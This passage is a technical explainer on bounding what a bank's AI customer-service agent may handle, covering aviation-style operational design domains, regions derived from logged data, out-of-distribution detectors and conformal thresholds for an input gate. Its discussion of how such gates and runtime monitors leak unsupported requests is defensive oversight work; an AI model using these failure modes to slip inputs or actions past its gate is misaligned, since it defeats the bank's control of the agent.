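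| Length of unattended work | Ten tool calls or five minutes after each customer message, whichever comes first | A counter and a clock | Tests on tasks that need all ten calls |

Two rules apply to the whole table. First, anything it doesn't list is outside the envelope, as in ASAM's restrictive mode. Second, when the context is longer than 10,000 tokens, the agent may explain a fee but may not refund one. The second rule works like the lower speed limit in rain. It suits a case where long conversations raise the error rate slightly, and the bank can accept that increase for explanations but not for refunds.

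Some of the bank's checks are more reliable than others. Software can count tokens exactly, and a server can refuse a €60 refund every time. But the task and language checks use classifiers, which make mistakes. Suppose each classifier wrongly rejects 1% of valid messages, and their errors are independent. They make ten decisions in a five-message conversation, so about 10% of valid conversations of that length would include at least one wrongful rejection (1 − 0.99¹⁰). The bank could avoid some of these rejections by letting customers pick a language from a menu, although customers might then type in a different one.

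EASA's distinction between a system and its model also applies to the bank. The bank serves companies, takes phone calls and answers letters in Portuguese, but the table excludes these from the agent's work, so staff handle them. The operational domain of the customer service is therefore much wider than the agent's envelope, and the bank needs enough staff to handle the requests that fall outside the envelope.

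Some conditions apply to many requests together. Suppose the agent receives 10,000 refund requests a month and the bank's loss calculation assumes that at most 0.5% are dishonest. Even if all 50 dishonest requests succeed, the bank loses no more than €2,500. If a trick spreads online and the share rises to 10%, the possible loss is €50,000, although each request may look as ordinary as before. Bank staff have to check this assumption by reviewing a random sample of refunds every week.

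### Common faults

Envelopes often contain conditions that nobody can measure. The checklist for the Olympic Park trial allowed snow and standing water in "small depths only", without giving a number. The prose version of the same ODD allowed both with no depth limit. Another sample ODD in Khastgir's specification allows curves with a "radius of curvature" below 1/500 of a metre, which is two millimetres. The intended limit was probably a radius of at least 500 metres. A human reader would guess this, but a program applying the condition as written would reject every bend. Developers can catch such errors by testing the written envelope on a few situations that clearly belong inside it and a few that clearly don't.

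The bank would make the same kind of mistake if it limited the agent to "ordinary requests" or to customers who are not under pressure from a fraudster. The agent cannot tell whether someone on the phone is telling the customer what to type. Making that condition matter less is safer, so the agent can send a refund only to the account that paid the fee. The table says "text" instead of "typed text" because a phone's dictation software produces the same characters as its keyboard. Since the bank can't exclude messages entered with that software, it has to include them in its tests.

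A second fault is to test conditions one at a time. Suppose the agent is right 98% of the time in short English conversations, 97% in short Spanish ones and 97% in long English ones. It could still be right only 80% of the time in long Spanish conversations, which nobody tested. Khastgir similarly warns that heavy rain and strong wind together can have effects that neither has alone.

Testing every combination takes many more requests. With three tasks, two languages, three context lengths and tools that either work or fail, there are 36 combinations. By the 3/*n* rule, 300 tests without an error put the error rate in one combination below about 1%, so all 36 need 10,800 tests. A smaller plan uses nine combinations, chosen so that every pair of values occurs together at least once, and takes 2,700 tests. It includes Spanish with long contexts, but it can miss an error that occurs only when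 the request also involves a refund and a tool fails. The bank might therefore add all the combinations that involve refunds, where mistakes cost money.

The envelope can also be wider than the range tested. In aviation, EASA's guidelines require developers to demonstrate complete coverage of the ODD, with no critical gaps, according to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026). Copying the context limit from the model's product page could make the envelope for the bank's agent too wide, because a model can fail far below that limit, as Grok 4 Fast did in Hadeliya and colleagues' tests. Testing only the two ends of a range can also leave a gap. If the agent does well at 1,000 and 20,000 tokens, it will probably do well at 10,000, but the bank should still test some lengths in between.

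Broad words can widen an envelope without anyone noticing. Under Khastgir's rules, developers who allow a general feature have to handle all its subtypes, including those they never mention, so a bank that lists "Spanish" has to handle Mexican and Argentine Spanish as well as the Spanish spoken in Spain. Language-identification software may not tell these varieties apart reliably, so the bank cannot simply exclude the ones it hasn't tested. It has to add them to the tests or remove Spanish from the table.

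Restrictive mode protects less than it seems to against conditions that nobody thought of. It defines everything unlisted as outside the envelope, but software can reject only what it can detect. Suppose the bank merges with another whose old fee records use negative numbers for charges. Requests from the new customers would pass every check in the table because no row covers the sign of a number, and the agent might read each charge as a payment to the customer. Comparing the new records with those from the tests could reveal the difference.

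## Deriving the envelope from recorded data

A written envelope contains only the conditions that somebody thought of. Most of the bank's limits concern one condition each. Its rule against refunds when the context exceeds 10,000 tokens combines two, and someone had to suspect that this combination mattered. Developers can instead start from records of the conditions a system has encountered and have a program work out the region those conditions cover.

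### What experts miss

Experts can often state the range of a single parameter, such as an aircraft's altitude. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster et al., 2026) points out that the relations between parameters are much harder to specify in advance. An aircraft's landing speed, for example, depends on the weather and the visibility. Ten parameters with five bands each also give nearly ten million combinations, too many for an expert to consider one by one.

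Experts can get the range of even a single parameter wrong. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* gives the example of a take-off function specified for speeds up to Mach 0.4. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed that speed during take-off. Designers who meant to include these aircraft would discover the mistake only in operation, unless they first checked the range against records of cargo flights.

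Records cannot reveal a parameter that nobody logged. The same paper uses the term "novelty" for inputs that meet every listed limit but would fall outside the envelope if the list included one more parameter. The merged bank's fee records, which contain negative numbers, are an example.

### Boxes and convex hulls

The simplest region to draw around recorded data is a box that runs from the lowest to the highest value of each parameter. A convex hull fits more tightly. On a two-dimensional chart, it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around all the points.

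Suppose the bank's logs contain two groups of conversations. In one, the context is about 18,000 tokens long and the agent makes one or two tool calls. In the other, the context is about 3,000 tokens and the agent makes eight to ten calls. A box around these records includes 18,000 tokens with ten calls, a combination that never occurred. The convex hull excludes that combination but still includes the space between the groups, such as 10,500 tokens with five calls, which never occurred either.

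Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center measured this effect with data for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. They removed all records in which another aircraft was within 300 feet vertically and at most eight seconds from its closest approach. A convex hull around the remaining records accepted 54.7% of the test points from the removed region.

### A kernel around each record

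Their own method builds the region from many small pieces:

1. Set some records aside for choosing a threshold later. Among the rest, merge those that are the same to within the recorder's resolution, so that a situation doesn't count more just because it was recorded often. The remaining records are the anchor points.
2. Place a Gaussian kernel around each anchor. This is a bell-shaped function that equals 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance. For a condition *x*, anchor *i* gives the local value *α*ᵢ(*x*) = exp(−½ Σ (*x*ₖ − *x*ᵢₖ)²/*w*ᵢₖ²), where the sum runs over the parameters *k* and *w*ᵢₖ is the kernel's width.
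3. Combine the local values: *α*(*x*) = 1 − ∏(1 − *α*ᵢ(*x*)).
4. Shrink kernels until every point known to be outside has a low combined value.
5. Count a condition as inside if its combined value reaches the threshold.

The widths depend on the spacing of the data. For one parameter, and ignoring a small minimum width, an anchor's width is *w* = *m*√(ln *N*) exp(−*d*/2*m*), where *N* is the number of anchors, *d* is the distance to the nearest other anchor and *m* is the median of those distances. With 1,000 anchors, a typical anchor (*d* = *m*) has a width of about 1.6*m*, enough to bridge the gap to its neighbour. An isolated anchor with *d* = 4*m* has a width of only 0.36*m*, so a single odd record adds little to the region.

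Suppose a condition has local values of 0.6 and 0.5 from two anchors and values near zero from the others. The combined value is 1 − (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.8. With a threshold of 0.7, the condition is inside the envelope, although neither anchor's value reaches the threshold alone.

Suppose the developers learn that this condition belongs outside the envelope, and they allow known outside points a value of at most 0.1. The program repeatedly finds the kernel that contributes most and multiplies its squared width by a fixed factor. If the factor is 0.5, each step squares that kernel's local value, so the first step reduces 0.6 to 0.36 and the combined value to 0.68. After five steps, the local values are about 0.02 and 0.06, and the combined value is 0.08.

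Christensen and colleagues prove that this procedure always finishes. In the collision-avoidance data, the kernels accepted 4.2% of test points from the removed region before any shrinking, and 0.55% after the team added records from that region as outside points. Shrinking can also exclude nearby conditions that belong inside. In the team's synthetic tests, it excluded at most 5% of the valid test points that had been accepted. The procedure guarantees low values only at the recorded outside points, so experts still have to exclude dangerous conditions that nobody has recorded.

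### Tests against other methods

The team compared the method with one-class classifiers, which learn from examples of a single class, in this case conditions inside the ODD. They gave each method 1,000 points from a region whose true shape they knew, then scored it by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. Precision is the share of accepted points that are inside the region, and recall is the share of points inside the region that the method accepts.

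| Method | Ring | Two separate discs | Curved band | Region with five parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christensen and colleagues' method | 0.990 | 0.985 | 0.970 | 0.856 |
| Kernel density estimate | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.986 | 0.692 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.983 | 0.882 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.817 | 0.997 | 0.337 | 0.868 |
| Convex hull | 0.901 | 0.482 | 0.332 | 0.632 |

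The Gaussian mixture, which fits a few large bell-shaped clusters to the data, was more accurate than the new method on all four shapes. The new method's developers don't claim accuracy as the reason to choose it. They wanted a region that doesn't depend on the order of the records and that excludes every known outside point. A kernel density estimate, which measures how densely records are packed around a point, doesn't depend on their order either, so the new method's clearer advantage is that it excludes known outside points.

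Results for the five-parameter region also depended heavily on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the method accepted 86.4% of the points that belonged outside, because many weak contributions can add up. For example, 50 kernels that each give a value of only 0.02 combine to 0.64. The team instead used the records set aside at the start to choose a threshold that would wrongly exclude a chosen share of normal conditions. This method kept out between 93.6% and 99.8% of outside points across three shapes, including this one.

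The aviation tests used two simplified parts of a next-generation collision-avoidance system, one that advises pilots to climb or descend and one that advises them to turn. The researchers had 622,110 anchors for the vertical part and 385,925 for the horizontal part, and they knew the declared limits of both. They set each threshold to exclude 10% of normal records. More than 99% of the test points the method accepted were within the declared limits, but it accepted only 59.2% of the points within the vertical part's limits and 46.1% of those within the horizontal part's.

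Most of the points the method missed were in places the records never reached. The researchers spread half of the test points evenly over the whole range and slightly beyond it, so the low recall doesn't mean that the method would reject half of real flights. Whether the low recall is a fault depends on the purpose. An airline couldn't use the system in some conditions it was designed for, but a safety case that relied only on these records would have no evidence for those conditions. The researchers checked the region only against declared limits, so the comparison doesn't show whether the system gives good advice inside it.

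### Why the method avoids learned detectors

A neural network could also learn to tell familiar conditions from unfamiliar ones. Christensen and colleagues left such detectors out because they need their own training and assurance, and would therefore require another ODD. If the bank trains a network to recognise unusual conversations, that network will be reliable only for some range of conversations. The bank then has to define that range and check that each conversation falls within it. If another network does the checking, the bank has to define and check a range for that network too.

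The regress ends when a check is simple enough to verify directly, like a token counter, or when the safety case can tolerate the detector's measured error rate. The kernel method can be partly verified directly, because anyone can recompute a value from the formula and see which records produced it. But this doesn't establish that the records are labelled correctly or still resemble current use. The team did not test the method with mislabelled records or with conditions that change after development.

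Avoiding learned detectors is reasonable for an aircraft system with seven measured parameters. The bank can't avoid them entirely because it needs classifiers to check languages and tasks, but it can test those classifiers on a stated range of messages.

### Modelling how often conditions occur

In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (September 2026), Wiesbrock proposes using a description of the ODD for a different purpose, to choose tests. The method starts with an ontology, a structured list of the things that can occur and their properties, and adds the probability of each combination.

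His example is a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs measures 94% accuracy, while one who uses the opposite mix measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there would be 90.7%. Either tester could have found this by weighting the results for cats and dogs by how common each animal is there. Developers can reuse old test results in the same way if the tests cover every kind of case.

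A large ODD has too many combinations of properties for anyone to assign a probability to each. In Wiesbrock's method, experts therefore estimate only how common each property is and roughly how the properties depend on each other, for example that snow goes with cold weather. An algorithm then finds a set of joint probabilities that keeps the stated frequencies and follows the dependencies as closely as it can. Developers can add noise where a dependency is loose. In a railway example, the model generates tracks, signals, road crossings and weather in realistic proportions.

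The probabilities also help decide how many tests to run. Suppose the bank wants to show that its agent's error rate is below 1% and expects the true rate to be 0.5%. If it accepts a 5% chance of each kind of wrong conclusion, Wiesbrock's formula gives about 3,130 randomly chosen tests. The 3/*n* rule needs only 300, but the agent must complete all of them without an error. An agent with an error rate of 0.5% would make at least one error in 300 tests 78% of the time.

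Wiesbrock criticises plans that cover combinations evenly, because their results don't estimate how often a system will fail in use. Such plans are still good at finding rare failures, which random sampling can miss. A combination that occurs in one request in 10,000 will probably not appear in a random sample of 3,130. An average can also hide poor results for one group of people. In another of Wiesbrock's examples, a train's detector misses people with dark skin 200 times as often as people with light skin, yet its average roughly meets the target. He recommends testing each group separately.

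Developers can use the German Aerospace Center's method to decide whether a condition is close to recorded ones, and Wiesbrock's to decide how often to test it. A rare condition can be well inside an ODD, so low probability alone is not a reason to exclude it. Wiesbrock's method has less evidence to support it so far. An early version produced test scenes for a railway obstacle detector, but a detailed trial and a comparison with conventional testing are still to come.

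### Using the methods with language models

Christensen and colleagues' method assumes a modest number of measured parameters, and their synthetic tests used up to twelve. The bank's logs include some suitable ones, such as the token count, the number of tool calls and the minutes since the customer's last message. The bank would first have to put them on a common scale, because a difference of one tool call matters more than a difference of one token.

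Categories are harder to include. In the horizontal collision-avoidance data, the previous advice to the pilot was coded from 0 to 4, and the method treated the difference between codes as a distance. If the bank coded English as 1, Spanish as 2 and Portuguese as 3, the method would place Spanish halfway between the other two, which would be meaningless. The bank could instead derive a separate region for each combination of language and task. Two languages and three tasks would give six regions, each supported by fewer records.

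The text of a message has no such parameters. Developers could use its embedding, but this can have thousands of dimensions, and no amount of logged traffic would fill a space that large. The individual numbers also have no agreed meaning, so an assessor who can question a limit of 20,000 tokens has no way to judge a limit on the 417th number of an embedding. Using an embedding also brings back the regress, because a learned model produces it.

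*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) reduces embeddings to a few numbers before classifying them. The researchers embedded about 40,000 safe prompts with three models. For each new prompt, they calculated four statistics per model about its position among its neighbours, such as whether it falls within the usual distance of a safe prompt. A one-class classifier used these twelve numbers to decide whether to flag the prompt. When set to catch 95% of the offensive messages in a collection called OffensEval, it wrongly flagged 2.0% of safe prompts. Nine standard detectors that worked directly on embeddings each wrongly flagged over 95% of safe prompts.

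Differences in style may explain part of this success. The safe prompts were mostly instructions to an assistant, while the OffensEval messages came from social media, so a detector could do well by recognising social media posts. On HarmBench, which consists of harmful instructions, the same classifier wrongly flagged 58.5% of safe prompts.

### Common conditions and safe ones

Both the kernel method and Ganguly and colleagues' detector depend on what is in the reference data. When Ganguly and colleagues used a set of "safe" answers that contained a lot of profanity, neither their detector nor any other method they tried recognised the harmful answers significantly better than chance. Christensen and colleagues warn that the region their own method derives will include any unsafe conditions in the recorded data and exclude safe conditions missing from it.

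The bank's past traffic shows what customers often did, not whether the agent handled it well. Suppose long conversations in Spanish are common and the agent gets a fifth of them wrong. Their records lie close together, so the method places them well inside the region. A customer with an unusually old account might fall outside it, even though the account's age doesn't affect how well the agent performs.

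Reviewing the records first only partly helps. The bank could use correctly handled conversations as anchors and mistakes as outside points, but the method requires that no point belong to both groups. Two Spanish conversations can have the same token count and number of tool calls even if only one was answered correctly. The bank would have to log something that distinguishes them or, if the errors are random, measure the error rate with tests and decide whether it is acceptable.

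Records from a deployed system are also biased by the limits already enforced on it. If the bank's software rejects every conversation above 20,000 tokens, later logs will contain no agent answers to longer conversations, so the bank would need separate tests to justify raising the limit.

The derived region is more useful for checking the written envelope than for replacing it. If the envelope includes a combination that the region excludes, such as 18,000 tokens with ten tool calls, the bank can test that combination or tighten the limits. If customer records fall outside the written limits, as the cargo aircraft did, the bank can investigate whether its experts missed something.

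## Building a detector for inputs outside the envelope and setting its threshold

Once developers have defined the envelope, software has to check every input against it. This software, called a gate, decides before the model acts whether to accept an input, reject it or send it elsewhere. It can make two kinds of mistake. The false rejection rate is the share of inputs inside the envelope that the gate rejects, and the leak rate is the share of inputs outside the envelope that it accepts.

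Much of a gate needs no machine learning. In the bank's envelope, ordinary software can exactly enforce the limits on input types, length, account status and tools. Language identification is less reliable, but the bank can use existing software for it.

The direct checks should run first, because they take little compute and leave fewer kinds of input for the learned part. After that, the gate mainly has to determine whether a request belongs to a supported task. "Why did you charge me €12 on Monday?" and "Can you raise my overdraft limit?" are both short English messages from a logged-in customer, but only the first is inside the envelope. To separate them, the bank needs a detector that scores each request and a threshold score above which the gate rejects it.

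### Five ways to score a request

The simplest score comes from a classifier that sorts requests into the supported tasks. For each task *k*, the classifier produces a number *f*ₖ, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

*p*ₖ = exp(*f*ₖ)/Σ exp(*f*ⱼ)

The maximum softmax probability is the highest probability the classifier assigns to any listed task, and a low value suggests that the request is outside the envelope. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) proposed it as a baseline but warned that it can be a misleading measure of confidence by itself. The classifier has to divide its probability among the listed tasks even when none of them fits.

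Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, used the logits directly. In its simplest form, their energy score is

*E* = −log Σ exp(*f*ⱼ)

and a higher energy suggests an outside input. Suppose the bank's classifier gives logits of 9, 3 and 2 to a question about a fee, and 4, −2 and −3 to a question about pensions. The maximum probability is 0.997 for both, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The energies are −9.0 and −4.0, so the energy score can tell the requests apart. In Liu and colleagues' image tests, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the average leak rate was 51% with softmax and 33% with energy.

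Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. For a text of *N* tokens, it is

exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ | earlier tokens))

If a model gives the two tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125, its perplexity on that text is 4, the same as if each token had a probability of 0.25.

How well perplexity works depends on the kind of shift. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) compared it with softmax on 14 pairs of datasets, using AUROC with outside texts as the positive cases. With short film reviews as the inside texts and business reviews as the outside texts, perplexity scored 0.987 and softmax 0.575. The classifier, which judged whether reviews were positive, was as accurate on the business reviews as on the film reviews, so its high confidence was justified. With news from five categories as the inside texts and news from 36 others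 as the outside texts, softmax scored 0.789 and perplexity 0.602. The bank's problem is more like the news example, since a customer asking about an overdraft writes much like one asking about a fee. A perplexity detector can also miss outside texts that are repetitive, because repeated text is easy for a language model to predict.

Mahalanobis distance uses embeddings. It measures how far a request's embedding *h* is from the average embedding *μ*ₖ of the nearest supported task:

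*M* = minₖ (*h* − *μ*ₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − *μ*ₖ)

Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the numbers in the embedding vary and how they vary together. A difference from the average counts for less in a direction where valid requests vary a lot. Suppose an embedding has two unrelated numbers, with standard deviations of 3 and 1. A request 3 units from the average in only the first number has *M* = 1, while one 3 units away in only the second has *M* = 9. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) introduced this detector. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) also describes a newer variant that first scales every embedding to the same length, so length no longer affects the score.

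The covariance matrix takes a lot of data to estimate. For embeddings of 1,000 numbers, it has about 500,000 distinct entries. With fewer than 1,000 examples, developers can't invert the matrix without adjusting it first.

The last score is a trained linear readout. Developers take the values *z* from one hidden layer of a language model and fit weights *w* and a constant *b* so that

*S* = 1/(1 + exp(−(*w*·*z* + *b*)))

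is close to 1 for outside examples and close to 0 for valid ones. The other scores describe what valid requests look like, whereas the readout learns a boundary between two groups. It therefore needs examples from both.

| Score | Access needed | Examples needed to build it |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | The probabilities from a task classifier | Valid requests labelled by task |
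| Energy | The logits from a task classifier | Valid requests labelled by task |
| Perplexity | A language model's probability for each token of the request | Valid requests, to adapt the model to them |
| Mahalanobis distance | Embeddings | Valid requests, labelled by task if there are several averages |
| Trained linear readout | The values in a hidden layer | Valid requests and outside requests |

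If the bank rents its main model from a provider, it may not be able to see the model's hidden layers or token probabilities. It could instead run a smaller open model alongside the agent and use that model's values for the detector. These values are enough to judge what a request is about, though they don't show how the main model represents it.

### Setting the threshold with held-out requests

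An energy of −4 or a Mahalanobis distance of 9 has no fixed meaning, so developers have to set the threshold from data. Split conformal prediction is a way to do this with a limit on false rejections. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe how to use it to detect outliers:

1. Finish building the score, and arrange it so that higher values mean more unusual inputs.
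2. Collect *n* valid requests that played no part in building it.
3. Choose a budget *α*, the highest acceptable false rejection rate.
4. Score the held-out requests and put the scores in order. The threshold is the score in position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), counting from the smallest and rounding up.
5. Reject any new request with a score above the threshold.

The bank holds out 999 valid requests and chooses a budget of 1%. Since 1,000 × 0.99 = 990, the threshold is the 990th smallest score.

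The limit holds because a new valid request, if it comes from the same source as the 999, is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places when all the scores are ranked. The gate rejects it only if it ranks in the top ten, which has a probability of 1%. The argument doesn't depend on what the score measures or how its values are distributed.

*Polysemantic Dropout* (Gupta, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) expresses the same rule as a p-value. To compute it, count the held-out scores at least as high as the new one, add one, and divide by *n* + 1. A small p-value means that few valid requests look as unusual as the new one. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) points out that the p-value can't be less than 1/(*n* + 1). With 999 held-out requests, the bank can't use a budget below 0.1%. A budget of 0.01% would require at least 9,999.

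The 1% is also an average over all the sets of requests that the bank might have held out, so the actual false rejection rate for any one set may be higher or lower. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024) give the distribution of this rate in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*. For the bank, it is Beta(10, 990), so the rate will be between about 0.5% and 1.6% nine times out of ten, and above 1% nearly half the time.

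A safety case may need more confidence than that. If the bank uses the 995th smallest score instead, there is about a 97% chance that the true rate is at most 1%. However, this raises the threshold, which lets more outside requests through. Novello and colleagues recommend such cautious estimates for certifying a detector, because ordinary test results can make it look better than it is.

### When the limit on false rejections fails

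The calculation assumes that future valid requests resemble the held-out ones. If the bank introduces a new fee in January, customers will ask about it in words that none of the 999 requests contain. Those questions are inside the envelope, but the gate may reject far more than 1% of them.

Gupta and colleagues checked the limit on two medical language models. Their score depends on how many of a model's internal units they can switch off before its answer changes. For the eye-care model, the false rejection rate stayed within the budget at every setting they tried. For the mental-health model, the rate exceeded some of the larger budgets, which they attribute to the held-out data. Their method would also be slow as a gate, because it repeatedly generates an answer and uses a second model to check whether the meaning has changed.

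Even when the overall rejection rate is right, one group of customers can receive most of the rejections. Suppose 90% of valid requests are in English and 10% in Spanish. The gate could reject 0.2% of the English requests and 8.2% of the Spanish ones and still meet its 1% budget. Angelopoulos and Bates address this by setting a separate threshold for each group. The bank would need enough held-out requests in each language, and it could set separate thresholds only for groups it can identify when a request arrives.

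The held-out set can also contain outside requests by mistake, because the bank will probably take it from logs that include customers asking for things the agent can't do. Suppose 20 of the 999 requests are outside the envelope and have the 20 highest scores. The 990th smallest score, which sets the threshold, then belongs to one of them. The gate will reject almost no valid requests, but it will accept about half of the outside requests that resemble those 20. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) found that such contamination often has this effect. If the outside requests have unusually low scores instead, the threshold can be too strict.

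None of this limits the leak rate. A detector that gave every request a random score would meet the 1% budget and still accept 99% of outside requests. In a more realistic example from Angelopoulos and Bates, a model that flags toxic comments on Wikipedia discussion pages missed 30% of them with a false-alarm budget of 10%. Developers can measure the leak rate only by testing the gate on outside requests, and the result applies only to requests like those in the test.

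### The SCOPE experiments

In *SCOPE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (June 2026) combine a trained readout with a conformal threshold to make a gate for language-model services. Information about a request's subject may be clearest partway through the model and harder to separate near the end, so they compare layers. For each layer, they fit a readout to valid requests and outside examples, using the layer's values at the request's last token. They choose the layer with the highest AUROC on held-out outside examples. They then set the threshold using only valid requests, aiming to reject no more than 5% of such requests.

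The language model doesn't change, and the gate decides before the model writes anything. In the team's timing test, reading the request took 9.6 milliseconds without the gate and 9.8 with it. SCOPE also includes a test for streams of requests, separate from the decision on each request.

The first experiment compared detectors on Llama 2 7B. When the valid inputs were film reviews and the shift was distant, the AUROC was 0.999 for Mahalanobis distance and 1.000 for the readout. The detectors differed much more on Banking77, a collection of bank customers' requests that the team divided into supported and unsupported kinds. Mahalanobis distance scored 0.67 and the readout 0.96, while softmax and energy scored 0.47 and 0.42, slightly worse than chance. To catch 95% of the unsupported requests, a gate using Mahalanobis distance would have to reject 83% of the supported ones, while a gate using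 the readout would have to reject 18%.

A second experiment used six conditions. The table shows the AUROC of two scores, both taken from the layer that SCOPE selected, and the share of test inputs that each score rejected at the conformal threshold.

| Valid inputs | Test inputs | Readout: AUROC | Readout: rejected | Mahalanobis: AUROC | Mahalanobis: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Text from a German–English translation set | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
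| Newsgroup posts | Sentence pairs from a reasoning test | 0.75 | 40% | 0.84 | 0% |
| Travel requests | Banking requests | 0.98 | 94% | 0.99 | 92% |
| 38 kinds of banking request | 39 other kinds of banking request | 0.45 | 4% | 0.70 | 18% |
| The same 38 kinds | Paraphrases of those requests | 0.60 | 13% | 1.00 | 100% |
| Film reviews | More film reviews from the same set | 0.50 | 6% | 0.50 | 5% |

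Mahalanobis distance had a fairly good AUROC on the newsgroup posts but rejected none of them. This can happen when a minority of valid inputs have very high scores. Suppose 90% of valid requests score below 5, the other 10% score above 6, and every outside request scores between 5 and 6. The AUROC is 0.9, but rejecting at most 5% of valid requests requires a threshold above 6, so every outside request gets through. A developer who compared detectors by AUROC could easily choose one that is useless at the required threshold.

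Mahalanobis distance rejected all 500 banking requests that another language model had paraphrased. The paraphrases didn't change what the customer wanted, so a service that supports the originals should accept them too. They were out-of-distribution but inside the envelope, and the 5% budget didn't prevent their rejection because the held-out requests were all in the original style. The same could happen at the bank if customers began asking AI assistants to write their messages, so its held-out set should include paraphrased, misspelled and dictated requests.

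The false rejection rate can also exceed the conformal limit without any deliberate shift. In a separate test of the thresholds, Li and colleagues measured false rejection rates between 1.1% and 4.5% on four datasets, but 8.6% on a fifth, a set of banking requests. A small held-out set can produce an excess like this by chance.

### How much the outside examples contribute

The readout's advantage in the first experiment could come from either of two differences in how the detectors were set up. The readout learned from examples outside the envelope, while softmax, energy and Mahalanobis distance used none. SCOPE also chose which layer the readout used, whereas the standard detectors used the end of the model.

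The choice of layer doesn't seem to explain much of the gain. On Banking77, Mahalanobis distance scored 0.70 at SCOPE's chosen layer in the second experiment, close to its 0.67 in the first. Li and colleagues also tried a simpler detector that used the chosen layer and the outside examples, but measured only how far a request lay along the line from the average valid request to the average outside one. It also scored 0.70. The large gain came when the readout could use the outside examples to fit a more detailed boundary.

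Other experiments also suggest that training a detector on outside examples is very effective. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* included a simple classifier that only counted words and was trained on examples from the same outside dataset as the test. Its AUROC was at least 0.967 in 13 of the 14 pairs. It did worse than softmax on the news categories, where the outside texts covered 36 subjects.

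*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (Shaheen and Mendelson, 2026) describes a detector built without examples from outside the envelope. It breaks the values in each layer of a Gemma 2 model into features that people can often interpret, such as references to company finances. It learns which features tend to follow one another from layer to layer in valid texts, and gives unusual sequences a high score. With newsgroup posts as the valid texts, its AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.99 on four distant datasets. On CLINC150, which has 150 kinds of valid request, it was 0.74 with the smaller of two Gemma 2 models and 0.84 with the larger. A rival method, which compares the model before and after training on valid texts, reached 0.87 and 0.85 respectively. The data differ from SCOPE's, but the results fit the pattern that detectors built only from valid examples have trouble with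 closely related requests.

A detector trained on examples from outside the envelope may fail on kinds of input that weren't in its training data. On Banking77, SCOPE's readout scored 0.96 in the first experiment and 0.45 in the second, and the paper doesn't reconcile the two figures. The outside requests used for training may have been more like the test requests in the first experiment. If so, 0.96 is a fair estimate for unsupported requests that the bank has already collected, but not for those it hasn't anticipated.

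More varied outside examples might help. When Liu and colleagues retrained their image classifier using a huge general collection of pictures, separate from the six outside test datasets, the average leak rate fell from 33% to 3.3%. Nobody has shown that this would work for fine distinctions between banking requests.

The language models in Li and colleagues' experiments are also old. Llama 2 is from 2023, and the other six are from 2023 and 2024, with at most 14 billion parameters. Within one family, larger models generally gave better separation, so a current model's hidden layers might do better. The team also didn't compare the readout with asking a capable model whether a request belongs to the supported tasks. That would take longer for each request, but it needs no access to hidden layers, and a bank should try it before building anything more elaborate.

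### A detector for the bank's agent

The bank already has plenty of outside examples, because its staff answer questions about mortgages, lost cards and business accounts every day. It can train a readout or an ordinary text classifier on these and the inside examples. It should leave some kinds of outside request out of training, to test how well the detector works on new kinds. Suppose it holds back 400 questions about pensions, and the detector accepts 40 of them. The leak rate for pensions is then about 10%, even if it is only 1% for mortgages and lost cards, which were in the training data.

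Some requests will be hard to label. Shaheen and Mendelson looked at the science and technology news that their detector most confidently mistook for business news, and found that much of it was about technology companies' earnings. The bank will get messages such as "Why did you charge this fee, and can you close my account?", which are only partly inside the envelope. Its staff need a rule for these before they label the data. Otherwise two people will label the same message differently, and the measured error rates will partly reflect their disagreement.

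The bank could also add a second detector, such as Mahalanobis distance, to catch requests unlike anything in either group. If the gate rejects a request when either score is too high, the false rejections add up, so the bank should split its 1% limit on false rejections between the two detectors. At 0.5% each, both thresholds move to the 995th smallest of the 999 scores. The second detector is worth keeping only if it catches outside requests that the first one misses, because the higher thresholds can let through more of them.

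The size of the budget depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. If customers send 10,000 valid requests a month, the gate would unnecessarily send about 100 of them to staff with a 1% budget and about 500 with a 5% budget. The larger budget would reduce the leak rate by an amount that depends on the outside requests' scores. The bank should measure the leak rate at several budgets on one set of outside requests, choose a budget, and then test the finished gate on another set. A low leak rate wouldn't show that the gate catches the requests that could do the most harm.

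## Checking whether the detector catches the failures that matter

The false rejection rate and the leak rate depend only on whether an input belongs to the envelope, not on what the system would have done with it. Some researchers therefore argue that developers have been testing detectors against the wrong target.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) proposed judging a monitor, a component that checks a model while it runs, by how many of the model's wrong outputs it stops. In the paper, a model's scope is the set of inputs it handles correctly. An ideal monitor would accept every input in the scope and reject all others. It would suit only that model, because other models make different mistakes.

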